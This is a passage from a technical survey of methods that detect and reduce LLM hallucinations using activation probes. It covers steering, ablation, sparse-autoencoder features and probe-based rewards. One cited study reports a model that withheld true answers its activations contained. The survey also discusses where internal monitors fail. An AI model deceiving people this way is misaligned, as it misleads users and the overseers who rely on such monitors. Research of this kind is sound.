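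Moving the threshold gives a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the accuracy of the rest. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports such a curve for CREDO, a method that uses a numerical readout instead of confidence stated in words. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 92.7% on the 90% of questions with the highest confidence, 96.2% on the top 80% and 98.6% on the top 50%. The readout gave 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 and 22 for two methods based on stated confidence, which tends to cluster on a few values.

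Obeso and colleagues tested selective answering on SimpleQA by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's probe score passed a threshold. The probe used LoRA adapters, so it was not purely linear. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. That would leave fewer than 120 correct answers per 1,000 questions, which they consider impractical.

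## What the signal tracks: recall, uncertainty or correctness

A probe can beat a text baseline and transfer to new datasets while tracking something other than correctness. When a model recalls a fact, it is usually right, and it usually gives the same answer confidently on every attempt. Because recall, correctness and confidence differ only in certain kinds of answer, a probe for one would also predict the others well on most questions.

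| Answer | Draws on stored associations | Same answer on every attempt | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recalled fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong answer from a strong association, such as Obama being born in Chicago | Yes | Usually | No |
| An invented answer about an unknown person | No | Usually not | No |
| A lucky guess | No | Usually not | Yes |

A test set made up mostly of recalled facts and invented answers can't show whether a probe tracks recall, uncertainty or correctness. Wrong answers that the model produces from strong associations are more informative, because a probe for correctness should flag them and a probe for recall should not.

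### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues studied this difference. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. (The Obama example is not from these data.) For each wrong answer, they blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name, so those tokens could not use the information the model had added to the name's vectors. They measured how much this changed the model's output probabilities.

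Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before blocking, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac12\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ when they have no overlap. In a made-up example with only two outcomes, if blocking cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.10, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking the name "Brenda Johnston" cuts the probability of "Portland" only from 0.10 to 0.08, the divergence is 0.0006, so the name had almost no influence on the answer.

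A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, and the unassociated hallucinations were about five times as common as the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues tested how well various scores separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

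| Score | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The gap between the two columns is their main evidence that activations reflect recall rather than truth. In the first column, a count of Wikipedia page views comes within 0.06 of the best probe without using anything from the model, so much of what the probes detect there could simply be how well known the person is.

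Part of the evidence is circular. Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations by their dependence on attention from the name, and they acknowledge that this guaranteed the dependence. As independent support, they report that corrupting the vectors over the name, or at the last token, also changed correct answers and associated hallucinations much more than unassociated hallucinations. The result for the name vectors is not very independent, because corrupting them destroys the same information that blocking attention withholds.

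Measurements taken without intervening on the model are more convincing. In LLaMA's middle layers, the vectors at the name tokens were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, while those for associated hallucinations were about as long as for correct answers. At layer 25, last-token activations for unassociated hallucinations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other groups, presumably because the prompt template dominates the activation when the name contributes little.

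The threshold also affects the second column of the table. Every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, but the correct answers had no such filter. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below the threshold and the rest have the same spread of divergences as the associated hallucinations. A score that measured only dependence on the name would then separate the two groups with an AUROC of

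$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5=0.75$$

without any information about truth. The probes' 0.58 to 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that activations contain even a faint signal of correctness. The filter probably selects confident answers too, because blocking the name changes a concentrated distribution more than a diffuse one. That would help explain why the answer's probability does no better than chance.

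### Popular subjects and the overall score

Associated hallucinations are mostly about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues sorted the people into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of the errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular group.

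An overall AUROC hides this. For a fixed probe and a fixed set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds of hallucination, weighted by their shares of the errors. Take a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.55 on associated ones. These are round numbers for illustration, since Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two comparisons. On the full dataset, where 84% of LLaMA's errors are unassociated, the overall figure is

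$$0.84\times 0.90+0.16\times 0.55\approx 0.84$$

With the mix of errors for the most popular people, it is

$$0.71\times 0.90+0.29\times 0.55\approx 0.80$$

The probe is now close to useless on nearly a third of the errors, even though its overall score fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. The real drop would probably be larger, because the 0.90 would also fall: when all the people in the questions are famous, fame no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, results on test sets full of obscure names will overstate how well a probe works for them.

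Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new prompts, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, which is close to the 29.5% it refused among prompts it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead produced refusals on only 33% of new associated cases and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

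### Features for uncertainty and for error

Instead of correctness, a probe could also track the model's uncertainty, which predicts errors well but misses those the model makes confidently. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate uncertainty from correctness with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of thousands.

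They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The entropy of the probabilities on the four options served as the measure of uncertainty. Patel and colleagues called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the rest. They then made two comparisons for each feature:

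- uncertain correct answers against confident correct answers, which varies uncertainty and keeps correctness fixed
- confident wrong answers against confident correct answers, which varies correctness and keeps confidence roughly fixed

In Llama, 700 features were more active only on the uncertain side of the first comparison, 255 only on the wrong side of the second, and 102 on both. The paper calls these uncertainty, incorrectness and confounded features.

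Among the internal features, only the confounded ones, which respond to both uncertainty and incorrectness, predicted errors well. Three of them, from layer 18, predicted whether Llama's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787, while the incorrectness features stayed near chance at every layer. The entropy of the output did slightly better than those three features, at 0.805, so in this study the internal features predicted errors no more accurately than the output did.

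The evidence that uncertainty and incorrectness have separate features is weaker. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at a significance level of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features with no information, a two-sided test would flag about 250 as more active on wrong answers by chance. Which features count as incorrectness features also depends heavily on how confidence is defined. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label and most of the rest became confounded, whereas 90.2% of the confounded features kept theirs. Interventions do provide some evidence for separate features. Switching off incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy, while switching off some uncertainty features lowered it sharply.

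The failure of single features also doesn't show that a linear probe would fail, because a direction can combine many weak features. In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found that no sparse-autoencoder feature explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness labels, whereas linear probes explained over 35%. The features most associated with wrong answers responded to hedging and abstract concepts, and those most associated with right answers responded to named entities and numbers. These look like properties of the text. The probes' 35% may partly reflect such properties too, because the model was judging answers it had not written.

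### Tracking accuracy or consistency

Even when a model is trained directly to predict its own accuracy, it can learn to predict something else. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They added a linear probe at the end of each network and trained it together with LoRA adapters, so the probe did not read frozen activations.

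The target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with this accuracy and with the consistency of the model's answers, which they define as

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln m}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities on the $m$ options. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. Questions like this show whether a predictor tracks accuracy or consistency.

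The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, which would normally be considered a success.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy on many questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted less than 25%, the score for random guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

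Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. The medical test included ophthalmology, which was a new topic. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely its prediction followed consistency.

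Their explanation is that a model can learn how well it does on familiar kinds of question much as an outside observer would, by seeing the results. That knowledge doesn't extend to new topics, but how concentrated the model's own answer probabilities are is information it has for any question. The order of learning fits this account. The models began tracking consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned how accurate their answers were on individual training questions, but didn't get better at tracking accuracy on the test topics.

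A probe at the end of the network is close to the output and could simply be reading the answer probabilities, so the researchers repeated the training with the probe in the middle. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but on science and medicine the predictions still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by about the same margin as before. On arithmetic, where they had followed accuracy more closely, the difference nearly disappeared. The consistency signal therefore exists well before the output, at least in a network trained to provide it.

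A probe that tracks consistency will miss errors that a model repeats on every attempt, and these can be common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that, among questions that led to hallucinations, the share whose sampled answers all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers share a meaning. Token probabilities retained some signal on six of the seven datasets, but between 21% and 56% of these consistent hallucinations had lower token uncertainty than the typical sound answer.

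Another model may be a better source of evidence about such errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations substantially improved detection. This improvement depends on what the second model has stored, so it isn't evidence that the first model's activations contain a sign of the mistake.

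### Errors despite knowledge

A model can answer incorrectly even when it has the relevant fact. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer just before getting it wrong, by adding up the probabilities of every first token that could begin an accepted form of the answer. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, these tokens included "Saint" at 0.244, "St" at 0.115 and "C" at 0.131. The model produced the wrong token "Mos" because its probability, 0.312, was higher than that of any one of these tokens, though lower than their total.

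The paper calls an error a commitment failure if the correct answer's first tokens have a total probability of at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest instruction-tuned models (about 1 billion parameters), 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper concludes in its subtitle that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer".

Most of these cases can't support that, because in about 80% of them the model's first token fitted the correct answer and the later tokens differed. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" may have come entirely from "Adam Levine". Counting only errors whose first token did not fit the correct answer leaves 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors. Even in those, a probability of 0.2 need not mean that the model knows the fact, since a model guessing evenly among three plausible names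 would give each of them 0.33.

Among errors with the wrong first token, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In the Qwen and Llama base models, which have had no instruction tuning, it stayed around 0.3 at every size. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make models more confident in such errors, which makes the errors harder to detect from the output. A probe that tracks confidence would also have trouble detecting them.

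Models' behaviour gives clearer evidence that they can have the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions that would fit either of two similar scientists, except for one added fact that rules out one of them. In the paper's example, a model must choose whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The model can wrongly choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

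Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 such questions, with error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% when they had only the two names to choose from. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In these cases the model has the facts but fails to apply them in the comparison, so a probe for whether a fact is stored would wrongly classify the answers as correct. The same problem arises with associated hallucinations, where the answer is also wrong despite stored knowledge.

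### What activations add to output confidence

A probe that tracks only uncertainty should fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Confidently Wrong* offers the best evidence that probes don't always fail in such cases. In the study, three models answered FinQA questions, which require calculating figures from company filings. The study sampled eight further answers to each question and counted the original answer as confident if all eight agreed with it. Depending on the model, 5% to 19% of all answers were confident and wrong.

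The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors among the confident answers. The output signals are token probabilities and the model's judgement of whether its answer is true. The combination is a classifier trained on all of them.

| Model | Best output signal | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
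| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probes clearly detect something that output confidence misses. Their advantage was largest for errors where the model found the right numbers but calculated wrongly, and for answers with the wrong sign. Refusals do not explain this advantage, because removing them changed it by only about 0.01.

It is less clear that the probes detect correctness. Most of their advantage was present before the model wrote any tokens, so it could come from the question's difficulty. The same kind of probe also had an AUROC of 0.625 on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, where it could use only surface features of the text. That control used a smaller set that mixed confident and unsure answers, so it is not an exact baseline for the table, but it suggests that the probes' real lead over chance is much smaller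 than it looks. AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when probes trained on FinQA were tested on a second set of financial questions, or the reverse, and the probes then usually did worse than the output signals. This is what one might expect if a probe had learned which kinds of FinQA question are hard.

These results don't contradict those of Cheang and colleagues. The numbers a model needs for FinQA are in the supplied filing, so errors are usually misreadings or bad calculations rather than false associations from memory. Activations could reveal trouble with a calculation even if they look the same for a recalled fact and a recalled falsehood.

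A stricter test combines the question text and the output signals in one baseline and measures what activations add to it. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for two cybersecurity tasks, using a baseline of the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples. One task was multiple choice. The other was a recall task in which a model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and numbers that do not exist in the catalogue counted as errors.

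| Task | Model | Baseline | Probe alone | Gain from adding the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | +0.002 |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | +0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | +0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | +0.060 |

The probes score much higher on recall, but there they add almost nothing beyond the baseline. Recording activations on a separate statement about each catalogue number improved Qwen's recall probe from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain rose only to 0.004. The baseline had an unusual advantage in this task because the same catalogue numbers could appear in both training and test data. A classifier given only the numbers reached 0.983, so it could largely memorise which ones were invented.

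The multiple-choice gains are more meaningful. Llama's gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the model's reply, but it remained clearly above zero. Activations therefore contain some information about errors that a baseline with both confidence and wording lacks. That information could still be about difficulty, because a classifier based on word counts can't recognise every kind of question that a model finds hard. The study of looped models described earlier ruled out difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, and activations still helped. However, that result may not carry over to confident factual errors in ordinary models.

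## Changing the activations and training on the probe's score

A direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. When a model is about to refuse, its activations may differ from usual in many ways, and a probe can pick up any of these differences, even if the later layers use only one. To test whether the model uses a particular direction, researchers change the activations along it and check whether the behaviour changes too.

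### Steering, ablation and interchange

Let $\hat v$ be a direction of length 1 and $h$ an activation. Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction, and ablation removes however much of it is there:

$$h_{\text{steer}} = h + \alpha\,\hat v, \qquad h_{\text{ablate}} = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of steering. If $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the score is 2. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ changes $h$ to $(3.8, 3.4)$, which has a score of 5. Ablation changes $h$ to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a score of 0.

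A score of 0 or 5 may never occur in the model's normal operation. Interchange avoids this problem by borrowing the score from another prompt. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses it to test directions for a person's birth year in Llama-2-7B. The method takes a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and gives its activation the score of a prompt about someone born in the 1980s:

$$h_{\text{swap}} = h + (\hat v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - \hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

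If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. According to the paper's subtitle, probes fitted without regularization favour features that are unfaithful under intervention, which is another reason to use the L2 penalty.

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so these experiments need controls. The most common control is a push of the same length in a random direction. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the probe's direction, so the push moves the activation just as far but hardly changes the probe's score. The push should also be short compared with the activation, because one several times longer than the activation mostly overwrites what the model computed. Reversing the push should reverse the effect. Experimenters also need to check the quality of the output, because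 a push that turns the text into gibberish also removes false claims.

### Pushing Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal

Kazei ran most of these controls on the refusal probe for Qwen3-1.7B, which separates refusals from wrong answers on post-cutoff questions. Kazei added the probe's direction once, to the last prompt token's vector after the final layer, and then let the model write normally. The table gives doses as multiples of the vectors' average length, with 30 questions for each kind of original reply.

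| Original reply | Outcome after the push | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal overall | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal overall | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Is still correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

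A strong push makes almost every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only 30% of them become refusals. For example, Jacques Audiard directed "Emilia Perez", but without a push the model names Luis Llosa. With a push of 0.9, it begins "As of 2024", like a refusal, but then confabulates another name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

Kazei then forced the model to begin its reply with "As", without changing any activations, and 37% of the wrong answers became refusals. Forcing it to begin with "No" turned 27% of them into refusals. The direction therefore seems to affect the rest of the reply only through the first word, although 30 questions are too few to rule out a modest additional effect.

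The random controls support the view that the probe's direction has a real effect at small doses. At −0.3, it left 12 of the 30 refusals in place, while three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels each left 29 or 30. At −1.2, however, one of the random directions turned 16 refusals into wrong answers, so much of the effect at that dose may come from the size of the change to the activations rather than its direction.

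The result is less surprising than it looks because the push is applied after the final layer, where only a normalization and one matrix multiplication remain before the next-token probabilities. When Kazei put the probe's direction through those steps, the ten tokens with the highest scores were all versions of "as", so adding that direction almost has to make "As" more likely. The experiment shows where the model's choice of opening is stored just before the first word, but not how the earlier layers make that choice.

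A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to its causal effect. Kazei fitted a second probe to the vectors before the final normalization. It separated refusals from wrong answers about as well as the first probe (88.9% against 89.4%), but a push of 0.9 along its direction produced refusal openings on only 41% of wrong answers, compared with 92% for the first. A direction optimized to produce those openings did so on 100% of wrong answers with a push a third as large, even though it was about 77° from the first probe's direction.

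In Gemma 2 2B, adding the same kind of vector to the activations turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. But that vector was about six times as long as the activations, and adding one of equal length in the opposite direction also turned 40% into refusals. Vectors about 0.3 and 0.9 times as long as the activations turned 30% and 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for vectors in two random directions. The results with these shorter vectors are better evidence that the direction matters.

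### Trying to make wrong answers right

Kazei found no comparable effect for the direction that predicts correctness. At the largest dose, 17% of wrong answers became correct whether the push was towards "correct" or away from it. Some correct answers also became wrong in both cases. Since the effect doesn't depend on the sign of the push, it probably comes from the size. Across all the doses, only 10 of the 30 wrong answers became correct, and 5 questions accounted for most of the changes. These were questions the model had already been close to answering correctly.

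*Detection Without Correction* reports an even clearer failure. In seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, the researchers added a difference-of-means direction to the last prompt token's activation at one layer, using six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations of the activations. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

An exact zero is odd, because a push that disturbs the model should turn a few wrong answers into right ones by chance, as Kazei's did. Perhaps the pushes were too weak to change what the models wrote, in which case the experiment hardly tested the direction. The paper allows that either the direction is not causal or the intervention was badly calibrated.

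Requiring correct answers also makes the test demanding. If a model has never stored the name Jacques Audiard, a direction shared by all questions can't supply it. A direction for uncertainty could cause the model to hedge and still count as a failure in this experiment. Refusals are easier to induce because the same words fit any question. Making things up is also easy to induce. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that steering with a "hallucination" vector, built from the contrasting system prompts described earlier, made a model start inventing information.

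Ying and colleagues found that steering along truth directions specific to one kind of statement generally strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but the effect was minimal when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. The general truth direction was worse for steering, even though it transfers better as a detector.

### Known-entity features

Whether a model has a confabulation state to detect may depend on its default behaviour. As Kazei reports, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that respond to known entities and suppress refusals. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models refuse by default. They refuse a question about an unknown person because nothing suppresses the refusal, while a familiar name activates the known-entity features, which let the model answer. The model can then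 confabulate if the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact.

Qwen3-1.7B seems to work the other way round. It attempts an answer by default and refuses only on some post-cutoff questions. Kazei searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features for a general marker of confabulation and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers responded to topics and phrasing. The search could have missed a marker, because it used a single dictionary at one layer that captured only about half of the variance in the activations. But if Kazei is right, a confabulation in this model is an ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing, so there is no distinct state for a probe to detect.

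The known-entity result is also less clear-cut in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino searched this model for features that separate known from unknown entities. The best one had an AUROC of 0.814. A logistic regression probe reached 0.887, but the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. Steering with this feature alone did not make the model's refusals more accurate.

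Switching off 200 features together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than switching off random sets of 200, but it increased confabulation. Another model checked the answers and found that wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. Random controls can show that an effect is specific to the chosen features, but not that it is an improvement. The starting accuracy of 8% is strangely low. The model may not know much about its "known" entities, or the checker may have been very strict.

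### How a model computes its stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used interventions to find out where a model's confidence rating comes from. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence. The model might compute the rating only when asked, or it might evaluate the answer before then and retrieve the result later.

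To tell these apart, they intervened on the line break right after the answer, which comes before the request for a rating and so cannot be influenced by it. Steering the line break's activation along a confidence direction raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering the last token before the rating also changed the rating, but mainly at layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model stores an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it later.

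The activation at the line break also contains information about the question and answer, which could have confounded the result. Kumaran and colleagues therefore took the line break's activation from a question with a low rating and inserted it into the prompt for a question with a high rating. The second question's rating fell. Inserting an activation from another highly rated question caused some disruption but no such drop, so the drop came from the confidence signal and not merely from the other question's content. The changes to the activations also stayed within the range of natural differences between questions.

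Linear probes could also predict the rating from the token just after the line break, but steering that token did not change the rating. Probing alone would not have shown that, of the two tokens, only the line break affected the rating.

The same interventions at the last token before the answer, which many confabulation probes use, had no effect on the rating either. A probe at that token explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break. So a model's stated confidence seems to come mostly from an evaluation it makes after the answer, and a probe applied before the answer detects something else, or at most an early trace of that evaluation. The answer was already fixed in the prompt, so steering changed only the rating, and these results don't offer a way to make answers more accurate.

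### What a null result can show

If a direction has no measurable effect, the first thing to check is how large an effect the experiment could have missed. When an intervention succeeds in 0 of $n$ independent trials, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 trials the limit is 0.3%, but with 25 it is about 11%.

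*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a null result with 1,000 trials per dose. A linear probe could recover the truth perfectly from the activations of a model that never answered truthfully when the prompt involved a rival. Steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers at any dose, so any effect was at most 0.3 percentage points. The paper points out several ways in which this could mislead:

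- The first set of pushes was at most 8.6% as long as the typical activation, so the researchers also tried larger ones.
- The model's rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the experiment could detect an increase but not a decrease.
- A fixed push might help on some questions and hurt on others, and the two effects could cancel. To test this, the researchers used the true answers to choose the sign of each push, which ruled out cancellation only in that version of the experiment.

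A null result for one direction also doesn't rule out an effect from others. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studies prompts on which Minerva-7B suppresses a true answer that its activations contain. Ablating the probe's direction restored the true answer on none of 25 prompts, while ablating the direction for the false answer's token restored it on 11. The second result is not very surprising, because removing whatever promotes the wrong word makes the next candidate more likely. But someone who tested only the probe's direction could have concluded that no simple intervention would work.

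Ablating a direction can leave a model's behavior unchanged even when the model uses that direction. Suppose that two coordinates each equal 1 when a model is about to confabulate, and that it confabulates whenever their sum is above 0.5. Setting the first coordinate to 0 lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the second coordinate is still enough to make the model confabulate.

This redundancy makes partial effects hard to interpret. Ghosh (2026) found that truth probes' scores shift with the persona assigned to the model, but that removing the probes' direction reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. The persona may work mainly through other directions, or later layers may restore what the ablation removed. Either way, the shift in the probes' scores explains little of the effect. *When role playing do models believe what they say* separates a persona's views from the truth by comparing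 statements that are all false today, only some of which a historical figure such as Darwin would have believed.

Positive results show that changing activations along a direction can change behaviour, but they don't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. For example, Kazei's optimized direction produces refusal openings very efficiently, but it comes from a search for any vector that would produce them.

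### Using a probe as a reward

A probe can also improve a model by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which doesn't require directly changing the model's activations. The model makes many attempts at a task, the reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The probe's score only has to be higher for better text, so the probe's direction doesn't need to have a causal effect on the model's output.

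Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters. Checking every claim in a long answer is expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a large sample, trained probes to imitate its verdicts, and used the probes from then on. The method has six steps:

1. Gemma answers prompts from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Gemini picks out the checkable claims and, with web search, labels each one as supported or hallucinated.
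2. Two probes learn from these labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is hallucinated.
3. When that probability is high enough (0.7 in the tests), a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim and to write a suitable passage.
4. Two more probes score the passage, one for retractions and one for corrections. They use the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the passage.
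5. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gives in words. Training lasts 360 steps.
6. When the trained model is in use, the system can insert the passage into the answer, so that the model continues from the corrected text. It can also sample 32 passages, let the majority decide between retracting and correcting, and keep the one with the highest probe score.

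In one example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion. It then added "actually, let me check that" and gave the correct number, seven.

The probes in this system use attention to weight each token's activation, which makes them nonlinear. The results therefore don't show that a linear probe would have been good enough.

### What the 58% reduction depends on

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, measured with the whole system running. If the original model would have produced 100 hallucinated claims, they divide up as follows:

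- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 disappear because the inserted passages make the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 disappear because the passages correct or retract individual claims.
- 42 remain.

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a reduction of 10%. Much of the benefit doesn't need the training, since the original Gemma reached a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted passages. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, attributes 24.9 points of this to the effect on later text. Interrupting a model after a doubtful claim seems to make it more careful for the rest of the answer, even if it hasn't been trained to write corrections.

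The 58% also counts retractions as successes. In a breakdown of the trained model's hallucinations, the probes detected 56%, and the model properly corrected 22% of those detected and retracted 36%. It therefore supplied the right fact for about 12% of all its hallucinations and withdrew another 20%. A retraction is useful to the reader, but the model can retract a claim without knowing the right answer, so a retraction is weaker evidence that the model already had the fact.

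Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts and tools. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the mistake and it will be scored as a success in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand, which reduces this risk, but an independent grader would be more convincing. The 999 test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts.

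The checks suggest little loss of output quality. Without inserted passages, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the 10% reduction does not come from making fewer claims. With inserted passages, it made about 59. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, and scores on standard benchmarks changed little. In rare cases, repeated or severe interruptions made the text degenerate.

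The main practical advantage of probes is their lower cost. Computing their rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with the original Gemma's judgement. They sampled 256 passages for each hallucination and chose the best one either by probe score or by asking Gemma to rate each passage from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings don't reflect, although the probes, unlike Gemma, had learned from Gemini's labels.

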